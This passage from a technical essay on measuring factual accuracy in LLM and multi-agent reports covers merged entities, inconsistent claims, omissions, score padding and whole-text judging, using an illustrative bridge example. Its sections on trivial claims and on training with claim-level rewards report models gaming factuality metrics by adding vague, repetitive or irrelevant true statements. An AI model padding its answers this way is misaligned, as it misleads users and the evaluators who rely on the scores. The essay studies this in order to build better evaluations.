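On MontageLie, DoveScore reached 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only about one point better than asking the same model, GPT-4o-mini, about the whole text. On the least shuffled accounts, it reached only 57.9%. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, so a current model may well do better. An LLM wrote all the false accounts, so they may differ from the distortions that people or agents produce.

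True claims can also mislead when a text merges two people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had models write biographies from five retrieved passages. One biography received a FActScore of 100% even though it combined the 1936 birth of Dick Hanley, a swimmer, with the 1970 death of an American football figure of the same name.

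Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against only that page. The table shows the results when human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies per model.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
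| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences from the passages, but it mixed people up more often. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did. However, its gap for Llama was only 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 from the annotators, so it probably misses many of the mixed biographies.

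A multi-agent system can easily make the same mistake. If one search agent finds a page about the Aldermere road bridge and another finds a page about a railway bridge of the same name, the writer may describe them as one bridge, and each claim will pass because one of the two pages supports it. The evaluator should therefore check all claims about one bridge against sources about that bridge.

### Claims that cannot all be true

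Suppose three agents contribute one claim each to a report: the bridge has six piers, two piers are corroded, and five piers are free of corrosion. The three claims conflict because two corroded piers and five uncorroded ones make seven, but any two of the claims can be true together. Comparing claims in pairs would miss the conflict, as would checking each claim separately if the agents had used different sources.

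*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proposes a method called QXR that finds such conflicts and removes as few claims as possible. An LLM first judges whether all the claims can be true together. If not, the method repeatedly splits the set in half and has the LLM check the parts, until it has isolated a minimal conflicting group, which would become consistent if any single claim were removed. When a conflict spans both halves, the method keeps one half in view while it narrows down the other. It then deletes a claim from the group and tests the remaining set again.

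The obvious alternative to QXR is to give an LLM the whole list once and ask for the largest consistent subset. He et al. compared the two approaches on sets of about 30 claims with planted contradictions. Asking directly tended to remove too many valid claims. On sets built from the VitaminC dataset, the seven models kept between 57% and 93% of them when asked directly, and at least 96% with QXR. However, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR on sets built from FEVER. In a third test, which used conflicting passages from a search system, all five models kept more valid claims with QXR, but three also kept noticeably more conflicting ones.

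The better results cost more model calls. The number of calls grows in proportion to

$$I \cdot m \cdot (1 + k \log N)$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $k$ the size of the largest conflicting group, $m$ the number of sets that must each be consistent, and $I$ the number of rounds of repair. For one set of 30 claims with four separate conflicts between pairs, this gives about 11 calls per round with base-2 logarithms, or roughly 44 in total. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the real number could easily be twice that. Asking directly takes one call, and comparing every pair takes 435 without ever finding a conflict like the one about the piers.

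A consistent set of claims can still be false, just as an error can recur in every run. QXR could resolve the conflict about the piers by deleting the true claim that two are corroded. The experiments would not reveal such mistakes, because He and colleagues accepted any smallest set of deletions that restored consistency, even if it removed the true claim from a contradictory pair. They suggest penalizing the deletion of reliable claims more heavily but have not tested this. Anyone evaluating agents should probably use only the first half of the method, which finds the conflicting group, and then recheck those claims against their sources.

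### Omissions

Claim-level scores don't penalize omissions. When the analyst drops "may" from the repair cost, a checker can reject the resulting claim, but if the writer leaves out the corrosion altogether, there is no claim about it to check. A report that says only "the Aldermere bridge opened in 1974" scores 1 of 1.

Measuring recall against a list of required facts exposes the omission. If the list for the Aldermere report has four items (the opening year, the 2023 inspection, the corrosion in two of six piers, and repairs of up to £4 million), the one-sentence report has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. The evaluator can write the list by hand or derive it from sources. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes several ways to compare a text with a collection of reference documents. One breaks the documents into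 statements, keeps the relevant ones, links them in a graph and looks for those that the text lacks. A simpler one asks an LLM what is missing. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a method for detecting misinformation, compares a text with other sources' reports and writes out the missing fact.

Even with a list, LLM judges miss many omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests them on AI-written clinical notes from which the researchers had removed facts. One version of the judge, which counted a fact as missing only if no part of it appeared, caught 46.9% of the omissions in a first trial with 32 altered notes. On 131 new ones, it caught only 22.9% and raised false alarms on 8.5% of the complete notes. A small trial can therefore be a poor basis for choosing a judge. Facts that had left a trace in the note were harder to detect as missing than facts that were completely gone,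 which suggests that a judge could miss the omission of the corrosion if the text mentions "the bridge's condition" in passing.

Fixed lists don't suit every task. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of a question about traditional dishes that use a certain ingredient. A good answer names enough dishes, but no single dish is essential, so two equally good answers could name entirely different dishes.

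The log provides a second kind of list, which shows what the agents found. If a search result showed that a 2025 inspection had judged all six piers sound, and the final report mentions only the 2023 inspection, the evaluator can find the omission by comparing the report with the log. The evaluator still has to decide which entries matter, since even a good report leaves out most of what an agent did. The log also can't reveal facts that no agent looked for, so the evaluator needs a list based on the task and written before the run begins to catch those.

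### Trivial and repeated claims

The source supports one of the three claims in the Aldermere writer's text. Suppose the writer adds six trivial claims, such as that the bridge has piers and that repairs cost money. All six pass, and the score rises from 1 of 3 (33%) to 7 of 9 (78%), although the text still contains the false alarm about safety and the wrong cost.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much this trick can inflate scores. They trained two models to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies. One was GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge. Its uninformative biographies had a FActScore of 82.2%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary biographies by the much stronger Mistral 7B.

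Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to check. An evaluator first lists statements that are obvious for the subject, such as "this person exists" for a biography. A small model then estimates the probability $p(c \mid h)$ that a claim $c$ is true given an obvious statement $h$, and the claim's weight is

$$w(c) = \min_h \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

If "people built the bridge" has a probability of 98%, its weight is 0.02. If "the bridge opened in 1974" has a probability of 2%, its weight is 3.9. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another, which removes repetitions. It also drops claims that follow directly from an obvious statement. In the Aldermere example, Core should discard all six additions and return the score to 1 of 3.

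Core also stops an agent from raising its score by listing alternatives. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary splitting gives one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core can instead keep the combined claim, because it is less probable than either of its parts, and the text scores 0.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
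| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 gained less from repetition, probably because a model must be able to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it. Core also lowered the scores of ordinary texts, most of all for medical answers (from 83.4% to 71.3%), so scores with and without it are not comparable. It relies on small models to judge entailment and probability, and someone has to supply obvious statements for each subject. Evaluators can add a relevance test to Core, but without one, a specific but irrelevant claim, such as the length of another bridge, would pass.

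### Training models on claim-level scores

Deliberate padding may be rare, but training can unintentionally produce something similar. Several teams have used reinforcement learning to reward models for high claim-level scores. The models usually scored higher afterward, but depending on the reward, their answers also became shorter, vaguer or less relevant.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards based on VeriScore. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The team then compared several rewards on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was better than the original model's.

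| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision, but GPT-4o judged those answers worst because the model had added true general statements that were barely related to the question. Rewarding relevance fixed most of this, and precision was less than two points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. VeriScore produced both the reward and the final precision score, though with different underlying models, and no human checked the answers.

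In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with Qwen3 8B. Training with a VeriScore reward lowered the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM compares answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, and its answers shifted towards safe, high-level statements.

A reward that judges the whole answer, rather than splitting it into claims, gave better results. A model reads the answer alongside retrieved passages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This reward lowered the share of wrong claims to 37.5% and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so almost all the claims removed were wrong. However,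 weakening the penalty for departing from the original model made the answers too short to be useful.

Later comparisons suggest that the gains from claim-level rewards depend heavily on the model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a VeriScore reward and measured F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. Average F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3 14B, but fell by less than a point for two smaller Qwen3 models. Their own method trains a model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer mainly from the reliable steps. It did better than the VeriScore reward with all four models. F1 does not measure relevance, so these results can't show whether the answers stayed on topic.

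Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and saw almost no improvement. They used only a tenth of the original training steps, so this does not refute the original result. But they confirmed that the reward had a weakness, as it rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Such claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers, including those of the untrained model. Removing them with a relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are probably too large, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the removals.

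*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained to avoid errors learned to give brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding it for making as many claims as before restored the length but lowered accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead combines a list of facts prepared in advance with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

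Developers who choose prompts or agents by factual precision could run into the same problem without training anything. They should also report how many supported claims are relevant, and compare the final systems on a measure they didn't use to choose them.

### Claims that resist separate checking

Suppose the writer recommends that "the bridge should close before winter, because two corroded piers cannot safely carry its traffic". The source confirms the corrosion, but the recommendation depends on the inference that the piers cannot safely carry the traffic, which no document states. A checker that requires entailment will mark that inference "not verifiable" whether it is sound engineering or a guess.

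Splitting can also lose the link between two claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that about 14 million people live in Tokyo because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true but the explanation is absurd. D-FActScore would not detect the error, because it tests only whether the facts belong to the same person or thing. Checking a causal explanation requires evidence about the cause, such as whether the council recorded the corrosion as its reason for closing the bridge.

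The forecast "Repairs will cost £4 million" misreports its source but may still turn out to be right when the final bill arrives. An evaluator can store the forecast with its date and check it later. If an agent gives probabilities, the evaluator needs many forecasts to see whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. When an agent makes a judgement, like "the bridge is unsafe", it should name its standard, such as a legal load limit.

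These cases are a reason to judge a whole text instead of its parts, and some evidence supports this. GPT-4o-mini detected shuffled events better when it was given the complete account, and a single verdict on the whole answer was a better training reward than a claim-level score. A judge that sees the whole text can also check whether the conclusion follows from the facts, which is often what the reader most needs to know.

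The main objection is that such verdicts are harder to reproduce and audit. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* recommends describing a complete answer by the order, grouping and importance of its facts. However, it warns that this structure is unsuited to reliable automatic evaluation, because judges are far more consistent on simpler checks. In *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, models that saw only a claim and its context could often predict how readers would interpret a message. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when it did so by omission.

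General quality ratings can also miss factual errors. In one example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, correcting an error raised an LLM judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale. Using such ratings as a reward increased the share of wrong claims from 61.9% to 65.4%. A judge that looks at the whole text therefore needs a narrow question, such as whether anything in the answer contradicts the evidence.

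Claim-level scores are not perfectly reproducible either. When Amatya and colleagues extracted claims twice from the same answers, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers. But readers can compare two lists of claims to see where the evaluations diverged, which they can't do with only two overall ratings, such as 6 and 8.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the claim list and add a few fixed questions about how the claims fit together. For the recommendation to close the Aldermere bridge, a judge could decide whether the events are in the right order, whether all the facts concern the same bridge, and whether two corroded piers are enough reason to close it. The third question probably needs an engineer. If two engineers disagree, the evaluator should record both answers with their reasons and leave the inference out of the factual precision score.
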